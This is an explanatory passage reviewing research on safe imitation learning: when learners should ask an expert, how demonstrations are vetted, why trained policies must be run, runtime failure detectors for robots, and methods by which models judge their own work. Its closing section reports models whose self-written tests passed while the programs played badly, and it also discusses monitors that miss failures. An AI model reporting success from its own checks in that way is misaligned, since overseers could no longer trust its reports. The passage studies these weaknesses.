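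EnsembleDAgger works on a similar principle. It treats a handful of networks as plausible models, and the expert takes over when they disagree. The method is practical for large networks but has no comparable guarantee. Networks trained on the same data may all be wrong in the same way, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

### How much asking is unavoidable

In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, where the learner can't safely try either action, one query to the expert is enough, because the expert takes the right action. But a learner in the real world keeps meeting new choices like this, and would be of little use if it had to ask every time.

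In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner that asks for help in a shrinking fraction of rounds is almost certain to suffer a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the expert never does. This holds even if the learner knows all the situations in advance.

Their proof uses a task in which each situation is a random number between 0 and 1 and there are two possible actions. They divide the range into many equal sections. In each section one action is perfectly safe, but knowing which one does not help identify the safe action in other sections. The other action is slightly dangerous, and the danger is greatest in the middle of the section.

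Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the learner asks 100 times. It has no information about at least 99 per cent of the sections, and in those it is wrong about half the time. If the danger changes as fast as the proof allows, each wrong action has on average a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The learner makes about 495,000 such mistakes, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about four in a million.

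The task is so hard because the expert's policy has no pattern to learn. Plaut and colleagues get a much better result when it has one. They assume that the policy belongs to a known set that is learnable in the ordinary sense, meaning that a learner shown the right action after every round would soon make few mistakes. They also assume that experience carries over between similar situations. If the learner uses the expert's action for situation $s'$ in situation $s$, the added risk is at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations, for some constant $L$.

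Their learner asks the expert at random moments and uses the answers to work out which policies in the set fit the expert best. In each new situation, it picks an action from one of these policies and finds the most similar earlier situation in which the expert answered with that action. If that situation is not similar enough, the learner asks the expert; otherwise it takes the action.

The learner may still be wrong, but any wrong action it takes would be right in a very similar situation. So the random queries keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the risk each one adds. If the learner makes 50 mistakes, $L$ is 1, and each distance is at most 0.001, the total added risk is at most 5 per cent. As the number of rounds grows, the learner can use a stricter distance limit. Both the fraction of rounds in which it asks and its total added risk, compared with the expert,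 then go to zero. The learner never has to observe how dangerous its actions were, which matters because in real life we can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

A learner can avoid catastrophe and still be useless, like the car in the garage. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to a learner that also has to earn reward, in a world where its actions affect what happens next and some can't be undone. They measure its regret, the total reward the expert would have earned from the same start minus what the learner earned. A learner that goes to Hell while the expert goes to Heaven adds a point of regret on every later step, so regret includes all the reward lost through the first mistake.

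The regret per step and the number of queries per step both go to zero. This guarantee is weaker than the one for catastrophe alone, where the total went to zero and not just the average. A small slip can leave the learner in a worse situation for all the remaining steps, so the proof multiplies the bound on harmful slips by the length of the attempt. The expert need not be perfect, but the learner is only guaranteed to do about as well as the expert.

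The progress towards independence can be extremely slow. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the bounds on regret and on queries both grow roughly in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

For large $n$ the exponent is just below 1, and an exponent of exactly 1 would mean that the learner keeps asking at a constant rate forever. The exponent is this high because the learner needs expert answers spread throughout the space of situations, and the number needed to cover a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The following table shows how much longer the attempt has to be to halve the guaranteed rate of queries.

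| Numbers that describe a situation | Increase in length needed to halve the query rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 times |
| 2 | 64 times |
| 10 | about 4 million times |
| 100 | about $6\times10^{60}$ times |

An image of 30 by 32 pixels, like those ALVINN used, contains 960 numbers, but a good description of the road would need far fewer. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of demonstrations could improve the bounds significantly, because the learner would no longer have to cover the whole space with queries.

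The learner also needs a perfect measure of how far apart two situations are. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3-millimetre spot and a 3.1-millimetre one probably carry a similar risk of cancer, so an answer about one is a good guide to the other. But if the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, the measure would have to place the two spots far apart. The learner would then need to know about the jump before it could tell that it should ask.

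## Outside checks on demonstrations and on the trained policy

If a learner can't judge its own behaviour and may not know when to ask for help, other people or programs have to check it. They can vet the demonstrations before training, test the policy afterwards and watch for failures during use. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed about 150 verifiers for robots and found that the checks that are fastest and use the fewest resources tend to be the least trustworthy. A person can see whether a robot has folded a towel properly, but watching takes time. A signal from the robot's own network is available at every step and takes almost no resources, but it gives information about the network rather than the towel.

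### Vetting the demonstrations

Behavioural cloning copies bad demonstrations as closely as good ones. Designers with large collections therefore often score each demonstration with a formula and discard those with low scores. In June 2026, Bedi tested seven of these scores in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*.

In a simple simulator, a scripted expert picked up an object and carried it to a goal. Bedi then spoiled 40 per cent of the demonstrations. In one version the defects were subtle, such as shaky movements or a recording that stopped early. In the other they were structural, with the gripper opening on the way and dropping the object. Five of the seven scores use only the actions, for instance how smooth the movements are. The other two also use the situations the actions led to.

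Bedi measured detection as the chance that a score ranks a random clean demonstration above a random spoiled one, so guessing gives 0.5. The second test was to train a policy on 150 of the demonstrations that each score kept, and let it attempt the task 50 times. The results for structural defects, averaged over three training runs, include these:

| Demonstrations used for training | Information used | Detection | Policy success (%) |
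|---|---|---|---|
| All, including spoiled ones | – | – | 36.0 |
| The smoothest | actions | 0.24 | 27.3 |
| Those with the least unusual actions | actions | 0.54 | 35.3 |
| Those most like the average path | actions and situations | 0.76 | 37.3 |
| Those most like their nearest neighbours | actions and situations | 0.86 | 48.0 |
| Only clean ones | the true labels | – | 62.7 |

The score for unusual actions was the best at finding subtle defects (0.97) but little better than guessing on structural ones. Subtle defects such as shaking do less harm, because shakes in different directions tend to cancel out over many demonstrations. A structural defect such as an early release repeats the same wrong action at the same stage of the task, so the policy learns it.

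Bedi acknowledges that the action-only scores missed the structural defect partly by design, since the experiment needed a defect that shows up mainly in where the object and arm go. It is also uncertain whether using these scores did harm, because the differences between the results with these scores and those with no vetting were within the variation between training runs.

In a second audit, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, Bedi (2026) used a more realistic simulator and spoiled 64 of 80 demonstrations by early release. Without vetting, the policy succeeded 3.3 per cent of the time. A score based on when the gripper opened was the best detector (0.80), but the resulting policy succeeded only 13.3 per cent of the time. Similarity to the average clean path was a worse detector (0.64) but led to 90.0 per cent success. Two scores that use only actions, one of them smoothness,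 led to 63.3 and 77.8 per cent success, though with large variation, so such scores can sometimes help.

This second experiment has an odd design, because it kept 60 demonstrations under each score although only 16 were clean. Even a perfect detector would have kept 44 spoiled ones, so the result depended on which spoiled ones remained. The path score also had an unfair advantage because it used the average clean path, which a designer can't compute without knowing which demonstrations are clean.

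In the audit, five scores were largely picking up the length of the recording rather than the defect. The spoiled demonstrations ran to the time limit and the clean ones ended early, so the scores appeared to detect the defect perfectly. When Bedi cut all the recordings to the same length, the scores' detection fell to between 0.44 and 0.76. Bedi recommends judging a vetting method by how well the resulting policy performs, which requires someone to test the policy.

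### Why the policy has to be run

The easiest test is to set some demonstrations aside and measure how well the policy predicts the expert's actions in them. A policy can pass this test and still fail at the task, for example because of distribution shift or misleading cues. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) measured how reliable this test is for a real robot arm that had to pick a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket.

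Cowling trained four types of policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations, and compared their prediction errors on 25 other demonstrations with the results of 930 real attempts. For each type, more demonstrations generally meant lower error and more success. But among policies of one type trained on the same demonstrations, the error did not predict which would do better. Comparing errors between types was misleading, as the type with the lowest error, trained on unedited recordings, succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts.

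In 96 per cent of this policy's attempts, the arm never moved. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the arm moves in every demonstration. A policy that stays still may even score better on them, since each recording began with a short idle period in which staying still was the correct prediction. The policy resembles the driving policy that keeps a stopped car stopped. When Cowling cut the idle periods from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, while the held-out error looked slightly worse.

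Two other policies had almost equal errors after training on 200 demonstrations (4.98 and 5.11), but one succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts and the other in 73 per cent. Among attempts in which the arm started to move, the success rates were 71 and 73 per cent. So the error was a reasonable guide to how well these policies did the task once they had begun it. Cowling tested only one task on one arm, and the light was dimmer than in the recordings, which explains some of the failures to start. However, Cowling also cites an earlier study, robomimic, in which the lowest-error version of a policy could perform 50 to 100 per cent worse than the best version.

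Measuring error only in the parts of a demonstration that are critical to the task helps somewhat. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) reports that, in simulated tests of policies trained on different amounts of data, ordinary error ranked the policies almost exactly backwards, while the restricted measure identified the best policy in every group. But the critical parts still come from demonstrations, so this measure can't reveal an arm that never starts moving either.

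Someone therefore has to run the policy and score the outcome by a standard other than resemblance to the expert. In a simulator, a program can check whether the bowl is on the plate. On a real robot, a person often judges the outcome and can make mistakes. In the larger study from which Cowling took the 930 attempts, a check against camera recordings led to corrections in 27 of 1,340 outcomes. Small samples are a bigger problem, because a success rate from ten attempts is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. Some designers save time by having the policy act in a video generated by another model, but Wan and colleagues point out that the video may show success where the real robot would have failed.

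### An alarm that needs no examples of failure

Even a well-tested policy will encounter situations that the tests didn't include. A failure detector can monitor the policy during use and raise an alarm, so that the robot stops or the expert takes over. Training a detector on examples of failure is difficult, because a robot can fail in many ways and some are dangerous to stage. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, March 2025) introduced FAIL-Detect, which needs only successful runs for training.

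FAIL-Detect first computes a score for how unfamiliar each moment is. For their best-performing score, Xu and colleagues trained a network on successful demonstrations to turn what the robot observes into random noise centred on zero. The score is the squared distance of the network's output from zero, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations. In one simulated task, the score jumped when a part slipped out of the gripper.

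The second step is to decide how high a score should trigger the alarm, using a method called conformal prediction. In its simplest form, the designer collects $N$ new successful runs, notes the highest score in each, and sorts these peaks from smallest to largest. For a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, the threshold is the peak in position

$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 successful runs and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, $k = 100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the threshold is the 95th smallest peak.

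This works because one more successful run under the same conditions would bring the number of peaks to 100, and the new peak is equally likely to hold any rank from smallest to largest. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the five largest, which has a probability of 5 in 100. The argument doesn't depend on what the score measures or how its values are distributed. With 19 runs, the threshold is the largest peak, because a new run has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding all the others. With fewer than 19, even the largest peak is too low to guarantee that this probability stays within 5 per cent.

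FAIL-Detect uses a version in which the threshold changes during the run, because some stages of a task have higher scores even when all goes well. It uses some of the successful runs to find the average score at each moment, and the rest to find how far above the average the threshold should be. In one real-robot test, only 12 runs were left for the second step. A new successful run has a 1 in 13 chance, or about 8 per cent, of straying further above the average than all 12, so the detector could not meet the 5 per cent target. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a later detector with a similar threshold, leaves out the correction that turns $N$ into $N+1$, and therefore treats its false-alarm rate as approximate.

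The guarantee covers only successful runs that resemble the earlier ones. Xu and colleagues tested a towel-folding robot with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula on the table, and a cleaning robot with a towel of a new colour. Using thresholds set under the original conditions, most versions of the detector did worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. New thresholds for each setting helped, but they required successful runs in that setting.

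The guarantee also does not ensure that the detector will catch any failures. A detector that gave each run a random score, regardless of what the robot did, would still keep false alarms to 5 per cent, but it would catch no more than about 5 per cent of failures. Only tests with real failures can show whether a score detects them.

In such tests, Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures. Guessing gives 50 per cent. FAIL-Detect's best scores in each setting averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on real robots.

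### How many failures the detectors catch

One weakness of FAIL-Detect is that an unfamiliar situation isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a policy can often cope with a block of a new size. In October 2025, Römer, Kobras and colleagues introduced FIPER in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. FIPER raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its choice of action is also uncertain. It measures uncertainty by generating many candidate next movements from the policy and checking how widely they scatter. It allows for candidates that fall into a few tight groups, because having two ways around an obstacle doesn't necessarily make the robot's choice of action uncertain.

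Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, look for unexpected changes instead. Their detector learns from successful demonstrations to predict what the camera will show a few steps later, based on recent images and the robot's commands. A needle lying on tissue looks normal in a single image, but it is unexpected if the gripper was holding the needle a moment earlier and received no command to let go. They set the detector's threshold using 19 successful runs per task.

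| Detector | Failures caught (%) | False alarms among successful runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FIPER, threshold with a guarantee | 72 | 16 |
| FIPER, threshold without a guarantee | 91 | 35 |
| FIPER variant, either sign is enough, threshold with a guarantee | 98 | 82 |
| Surgical detector, camera on the robot's wrist | 95.6 | 2.5 |
| Surgical detector, fixed camera | 46.2 | 0.0 |
| FAIL-Detect's score on the surgical tasks, wrist camera | 61.9 | 2.5 |

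The FIPER results and the surgical ones come from different tasks, so they aren't directly comparable. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over target false-alarm rates from 1 to 10 per cent, so the average false-alarm rate should have been at most 5.5 per cent. It was 16 per cent, probably because many of the tests changed the objects or their positions. Römer and colleagues also used the same successful runs to train part of the detector and to set its threshold, which the guarantee strictly doesn't allow.

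The surgical detector caught 95.6 per cent of 320 failures, but 230 of these were staged, for example by making the gripper open or blurring the image with simulated blood. It caught 98.7 per cent of the staged failures and 87.8 per cent of those that arose naturally. All the tests used simulated or synthetic tissue. On average the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began, which may be too late if the failure is a cut in the wrong place.

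*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, August 2026) is meant to make detectors more reliable when conditions change. The researchers add distracting objects and reword the instructions, then use the resulting runs both to train the detector and to set its threshold. Unlike the other detectors, SAFECAST needs examples of failure, because it learns from runs labelled as successes or failures.

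Rajaprakash and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, rather than a detection rate. Compared with the same kind of detector without the altered runs, SAFECAST raised the average F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54 on one real-robot policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 on another. But the first policy failed more often than it succeeded, so an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the false-alarm guarantee when conditions change in ways the altered runs didn't cover.

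A detector that looks for unfamiliar situations may miss failures that look familiar. Cowling's motionless arm was in its normal starting position, which appears in every unedited demonstration, so the detector's unfamiliarity score might never rise. A simple time limit would catch that failure. Huang and colleagues likewise suggest that a frozen camera may need only a dedicated check, not a learned detector.

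## How learners come to judge their own output

A learner that can judge its own output needs fewer outside checks, which take time, and can practise without an expert. Learners sometimes gain this ability by learning to produce good answers, but not reliably. The methods that add it after imitation all use information that plain copying ignores.

### Producing answers and recognising them

People who can solve an equation can usually tell whether someone else has solved it correctly, but this is less consistently true of language models. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 on the same mathematics problems in two ways. To teach a model to generate solutions, they had it write eight for each problem. A program compared the final answers with an answer key, and reinforcement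 learning made solutions with correct answers more likely. To teach a model to check solutions, they rewarded it only for judging correctly whether one of its own was right. Half the solutions it judged were wrong, so it couldn't do well by approving everything.

The models then judged solutions from a different model. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | After learning to generate | After learning to check |
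|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Learning to generate had almost no effect on the smallest model's checking, which stayed below chance, and it made the middle model worse at checking. But the largest model's checking improved by 4.4 points when it learned to generate, nearly as much as the 5.0 points it gained when it learned to check. Chen and colleagues didn't test larger models, and the gap between the two kinds of training may be a weakness of small models.

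Learning to check solutions also made models better at producing them. Models trained only on checking solved about as many problems as those trained on solving them (38.4 per cent against 38.9 for the largest model, averaged over six tests), and the largest needed only a quarter as much text. Chen and colleagues think this is because the model detects its mistakes sooner. When they planted errors in the first part of a solution and asked the model to continue, the one trained on checking recovered more often. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the largest model its best average, 40.3 per cent.

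This evidence is indirect for a learner that can only imitate, because Chen and colleagues taught generation by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts. Imitation gives no such scores, so it might teach even less about checking, but the experiment doesn't show this. Both kinds of training in the experiment also relied on an answer key.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested supervised fine-tuning directly and found that recognition came before recall. They invented 150 facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and fine-tuned eight models on sentences that stated these facts, with no questions in the training data. All the models learned to tell the true cure from a plausible false one before they could name the cure. With more training, the ability to name it usually caught up. When the models then learned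 unrelated facts, they forgot how to name the cure much faster than how to recognise it.

The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Davidson and colleagues distinguish facts from computation, where checking a solution means working through it. A model can recognise a fact if the right pair of names seems familiar from the training sentences, but that familiarity is little help in finding a wrong step in a new proof.

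Familiarity can also mislead a learner. Davidson and colleagues next changed the answer to each fact and trained the models on the new version. The models then gave the new answer, but when asked to check, they accepted both the new and old answers. The training sentences did not mark the old answer as wrong. A learner that copies an expert who has changed their mind may therefore behave as the expert now does but still approve of what the expert has given up.

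A model can even become a good judge without being able to produce a single good answer. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove this for a score that depends only on how training has changed the model's probabilities:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\beta$ is a constant. The score that Li and colleagues derive from a fine-tuned model has the same form, with the halfway checkpoint as the reference. Suppose the original model answers correctly once in a billion attempts. If training doubles the probability of every correct answer and takes the difference evenly from the wrong ones, the correct answers all score about $0.69\beta$ and the wrong ones about zero. The score then separates correct answers from wrong ones perfectly, although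 the model still answers correctly only twice in a billion attempts.

Razin and colleagues confirmed this with a puzzle that involves finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. A small language model learned to pick the valid route out of a pair 99.3 per cent of the time on new networks, but it never produced a valid route itself. However, it learned from pairs of one valid and one invalid route, while an imitator sees only valid ones. Such scores also depend heavily on wording, and were less accurate than those of a separate scoring layer when the answers were paraphrases or translations of familiar ones.

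### Trying what the expert did not do

In many computer environments, a learner can try actions that the expert didn't take and see what happens. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, do this with language models that shop online, plan trips or carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. They collect the data in three steps:

1. Take a situation from a demonstration and have the learner propose several actions other than the expert's.
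2. Carry out each of these actions from that situation.
3. Record what the environment shows next, such as an error message or a new web page.

Zhang and colleagues use the results, which nobody scores, in two ways. In "implicit world modelling", the learner first trains to predict what each action leads to, and then trains on the demonstrations as usual. In "self-reflection", the learner sees the results of the expert's action and of an alternative, and explains in writing why the expert's action was better. It then trains to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action. For example, a shopper with a budget of $20 wants a shirt, the expert clicks on a blue one for $15, and the learner proposes a red one for $30. The learner then explains that the red shirt costs too much, a lesson it can apply to other purchases.

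The following success rates (in per cent) are for the model Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Imitation only | With predicted outcomes | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Trip planning (TravelPlanner) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Website tasks (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

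Both methods beat imitation with all three models on all eight tasks. In online shopping, an eighth of the demonstrations was enough to beat imitation trained on the full set. Explanations helped most where the learner had to satisfy several constraints at once, as in trip planning.

The learner needed to see the results of its alternative actions. When it wrote reasons for the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, its success rate in online shopping fell from 47.3 to 25.0 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these reasons contained invented facts. Training the learner only to prefer the expert's action to its own alternatives raised the rate to at most 53.1 per cent before training collapsed.

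Self-reflection depends on the expert's action being the better one. If the alternative was just as good, like answering 23 when the expert answers 29, the learner has to invent a fault in it. Zhang and colleagues found that explanations worked best with two to four alternatives per situation, because larger sets sometimes included other actions that led to success. Predicting outcomes doesn't depend on the expert's action being better, but it doesn't show the learner which outcomes are good either. Both methods also need an environment, such as a simulated shop, where wrong actions are harmless and the learner can return to the expert's situation. A real shop doesn't meet these conditions once it has charged a customer's card.

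In *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) train a model without using an expert's actions. The model tries to fix a bug in a program, reviews what happened, including any test results, and writes an account of which decision mattered and why. It trains only on this account, not on its actions. After 20 rounds of updates, a model with 4 billion parameters fixed 49.2 per cent of a set of 500 new bugs, up from 44.2 per cent. Reinforcement learning reached 48.0 per cent after 40 rounds, a difference of six bugs that could easily be chance.

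The method can also bring some improvement where reinforcement learning gets no signal. The model had failed all 64 attempts at one bug, but after 40 rounds of explaining its failures on that bug alone, it succeeded 1.75 per cent of the time. This shows that explaining failures can improve how a model acts, but not that the explanations are accurate, since nobody filtered them for quality.

### Counting the steps that remain

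A recording of a completed task contains a useful measurement that behavioural cloning ignores, which is how many steps each moment was from the end. Seyed Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, train a robot's network to predict this number along with the expert's action. Let $d(o,g)$ be the predicted number of steps needed to reach goal $g$ when the cameras show $o$. The reward for an action is the drop in this number:

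$$r_t=d(o_t,g)-d(o_{t+1},g)$$

If the prediction falls from 40 steps to 37 after a movement, the robot earns 3 points. If the robot then drops the part it was holding and the prediction jumps to 60, it loses 23. The same prediction tells the robot when it has finished, because $d$ is then close to zero. Training has two stages:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained network on the demonstrations, to predict both the actions and the steps left.
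2. Freeze one copy of the network as the judge, and let another copy control the robots. Each attempt ends when the judge detects success, time runs out or a person steps in. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the actions that led to progress, and the robots try again.

Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues tested this on real robot arms that push blocks around a table. Cloning succeeded about 62 per cent of the time with a fifth of the available demonstrations, and using four times as many demonstrations made almost no difference. Practice raised the success rate to about 87 per cent in both cases. The practice took about 20 hours and added only about 3 per cent to the number of attempts at this kind of task. One person could look after all the robots, because the job was mainly putting back blocks that had fallen off the table.

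The judge also worked for a task that was not in any of the demonstrations. The researchers replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which tends to spin when pushed in the wrong place. In about eight hours of practice on two robots, the success rate rose from about 63 to 85 per cent, and the robots learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips.

The demonstrations contained no bananas, so they can't fully explain this. The network had already trained on images and text from the web. In the simulated version of the block task, judges built from an untrained network gave hardly any improvement when there were few demonstrations. Judges built from separately trained vision and language networks did better, but not as well as judges built from a network trained on images and text together. So the robot's ability to judge progress came partly from the expert and partly from general knowledge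 it already had.

The prediction estimates how long the expert would take from a given situation, not how long the learner would. The learner can still beat the expert by taking a more direct route through situations from which the expert would finish quickly. In a simple navigation task, the expert always visited five other points before going to the target. The cloned policy copied these detours, but practice made the routes nearly direct. However, if the learner found a better technique that the expert would have trouble completing, the prediction might register it as a step backwards.

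The judge is also limited to what the cameras show. In a simulated task where a robot had to push a peg all the way into a socket, the cameras didn't show whether the peg had reached the end, so Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues had to add a small reward from the simulator's record of success. On a real robot, that information would have to come from another sensor or a person.

### Learning to criticise with the answer in view

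A robot that drops a peg makes a visible mistake. A mistake in a long mathematical argument can be much harder to see, and knowing that the final answer is wrong doesn't show where the argument failed. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, start from the observation that a model can often find a mistake it would otherwise miss if it can compare the attempt with a correct solution. They use this to train a verifier, which reads an attempt, accepts or rejects it, and explains what is wrong:

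1. A language model attempts a problem.
2. The verifier, which sees only the problem and the attempt, writes a verdict and criticism.
3. A second copy of the model, the teacher, also sees the correct solution. It works out how probable each possible next word of the criticism should be.
4. Training moves the verifier's probabilities towards the teacher's. The verifier also earns a reward for each correct verdict.

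After training, the verifier works without access to correct solutions. It criticises an attempt, the first model revises the attempt, and this repeats until the verifier accepts the result or 20 rounds have passed.

Copying a teacher that knows more can train a learner to guess, but the risk is probably smaller here, because a careful reader could find a flaw in an argument without seeing the correct solution. It also matters that the teacher responds to the verifier's own writing, as the expert in DAgger responds to the learner's situations. When Wu and Raghunathan instead had the verifier copy criticism the teacher had written, the verifier didn't improve. They attribute this to distribution shift, since in use the verifier has to continue from its own words.

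Wu and Raghunathan tested the method with Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems that the model rarely or never solved in 32 attempts. On the problems it rarely solved, it reached a correct answer 20.6 per cent of the time when revising with an untrained verifier and 27.4 per cent with the trained one. A model four times as large was correct 17.8 per cent of the time without a verifier. On science questions that Qwen3-8B had never answered correctly in the initial tests, accuracy was 2.1 per cent with the untrained verifier and 21.0 per cent with the trained one.

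The untrained verifier accepted more attempts each round while accuracy stayed flat. When both verifiers accepted the same share of attempts, the trained verifier's acceptances were three to five times as likely to be correct as the untrained one's. Its explanations were also more useful. When Wu and Raghunathan supplied the true verdicts, so that only the explanations differed, the trained verifier's explanations led to 3.2 percentage points more correct answers than the untrained one's on the less difficult mathematics problems.

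Practising with criticism also improved the model's first attempts. Wu and Raghunathan took a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and continued its training with the verifier's comments available between attempts. Its first-attempt accuracy on the less difficult problems rose from 36.7 to 47.7 per cent. The same amount of extra reinforcement learning without the verifier gave no gain.

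The correct solutions in this method are demonstrations, so a learner can use an expert's answers to learn to find faults in its own work. This works only if the learner compares those answers with its own attempts, which it does not do in behavioural cloning. As with critics learned from demonstrations, the comparison is probably most reliable when each problem has one right answer. Wu and Raghunathan leave open whether the method works for programming and open-ended questions.

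### When to move on from imitation

Learning by practice requires a policy that sometimes succeeds. The reinforcement learning method that Chen and colleagues used, GRPO, makes this requirement explicit. The model attempts each problem several times, and the method compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the average for the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

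Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, none of them differs from the average and the model learns nothing from them. With eight attempts and a success rate of $p$, the chance that some succeed and some fail is $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$. This is about 8 per cent when the model succeeds one time in a hundred, 57 per cent when it succeeds one time in ten, and over 99 per cent when it succeeds half the time.

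*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes two runs in which practice started too soon. In the first, the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the model couldn't yet do the task. In the second, a model that was supposed to use a search engine wrote malformed queries, so every attempt failed in the same way. After a few hundred demonstrations fixed the format, some attempts succeeded and others didn't, and the model could begin to learn from the reward. Verma warns that this failure is easy to overlook because a flat reward can look like stable training.

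Verma advises using imitation to teach the form of a task and reinforcement learning to teach decisions that depend on the situation. After imitation, the search model wrote tidy queries, but it answered after a single search even when the results were poor. It had seen hundreds of examples of people searching again, but hadn't learned when a second search was worthwhile. If a task requires only a fixed format or procedure, Verma recommends staying with imitation, which costs less and fails less often. Verma also recommends this when nobody can check the outcome, because reinforcement learning will then optimise a proxy for it.

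Imitation can also go on too long. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from three checkpoints of the same model, saved after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the demonstrations. Training eventually collapsed from the 1-pass and 16-pass checkpoints. Before reinforcement learning, the 16-pass checkpoint had answered more questions correctly on the first try than the 8-pass one, so accuracy alone would have led a designer to choose the wrong checkpoint. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that checkpoints with too much imitation training may give less varied answers, which leaves reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives. It mentions measuring this variety before reinforcement learning begins.

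However, *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found no such upper limit. Reinforcement learning began to generalise well only after about 2,000 steps of imitation, when the prediction error had fallen to a certain level, and further imitation did no harm. The tool-using model's demonstrations may have contained noise, which the model would copy more faithfully the longer it imitated them. If so, the right stopping point depends on the quality of the demonstrations, and a designer has to find it by trying several checkpoints.

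What the learner does before practice also matters. Zhang and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning on models that had only imitated the expert and on models that had also tried alternatives to the expert's actions. The models that had tried alternatives ended up performing better on all three tasks. Models that skipped imitation did worst and trained unstably.

Practice has limits too. In Verma's experiments, reinforcement learning raised the share of questions a model answered correctly on the first try by about two percentage points, but lowered the share it answered correctly at least once in 64 tries by about three. The model became more reliable at things it could already do but lost some answers it used to find occasionally. The reward can also be misleading. In one run, it stayed at 0.50 while the model's accuracy on real questions fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent.

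### Tests that a learner writes for itself

A designer might let the learner develop its own tests as it improves, hoping to avoid bad rewards. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write programs to play five Atari games. Each model had ten rounds to revise both its program and the tests for it. The researchers separately measured each program's real performance and hid the results from the model.

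In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests. In 15 of them, it played worse than random button-pressing. GPT-5.5's program for the table-tennis game Pong passed all of the model's tests but lost 21–0, the worst possible result.

The hidden evaluation was somewhat harder than the models could have predicted because it changed how the games responded, for example by sometimes repeating the previous button press. Some failures may therefore be due to unfamiliar conditions rather than careless tests. But a model that tests its own work will usually face this problem, since it can only test for conditions it has predicted.

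Some models never found a good strategy, while others found one and then lost it. In one run of the brick-breaking game Breakout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached a real score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. The program scored close to perfect on the model's own tests throughout, so those tests did not show when the model's changes made the program worse.

Stricter rules for the tests didn't solve the problem. When Guo and colleagues allowed the models only to strengthen their tests, four of the six models they compared on Breakout did worse than without the rule. Requiring each program to beat a trivial opponent had the same result. A model can add difficult tests that have little to do with how the game is played.

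A small outside check worked better. Before a new program could replace the old one, both played a set of hidden games, and the old one stayed if the new one was clearly worse. The model learned only whether its program had been accepted. With this check, all six models had higher final Breakout scores, and Gemini-3-Flash's average rose from 7.9 to 30.0. For some models, much of the benefit disappeared when they were also told how their programs had scored in the hidden games. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro averaged 35.1 without this information and 12.7 with it.

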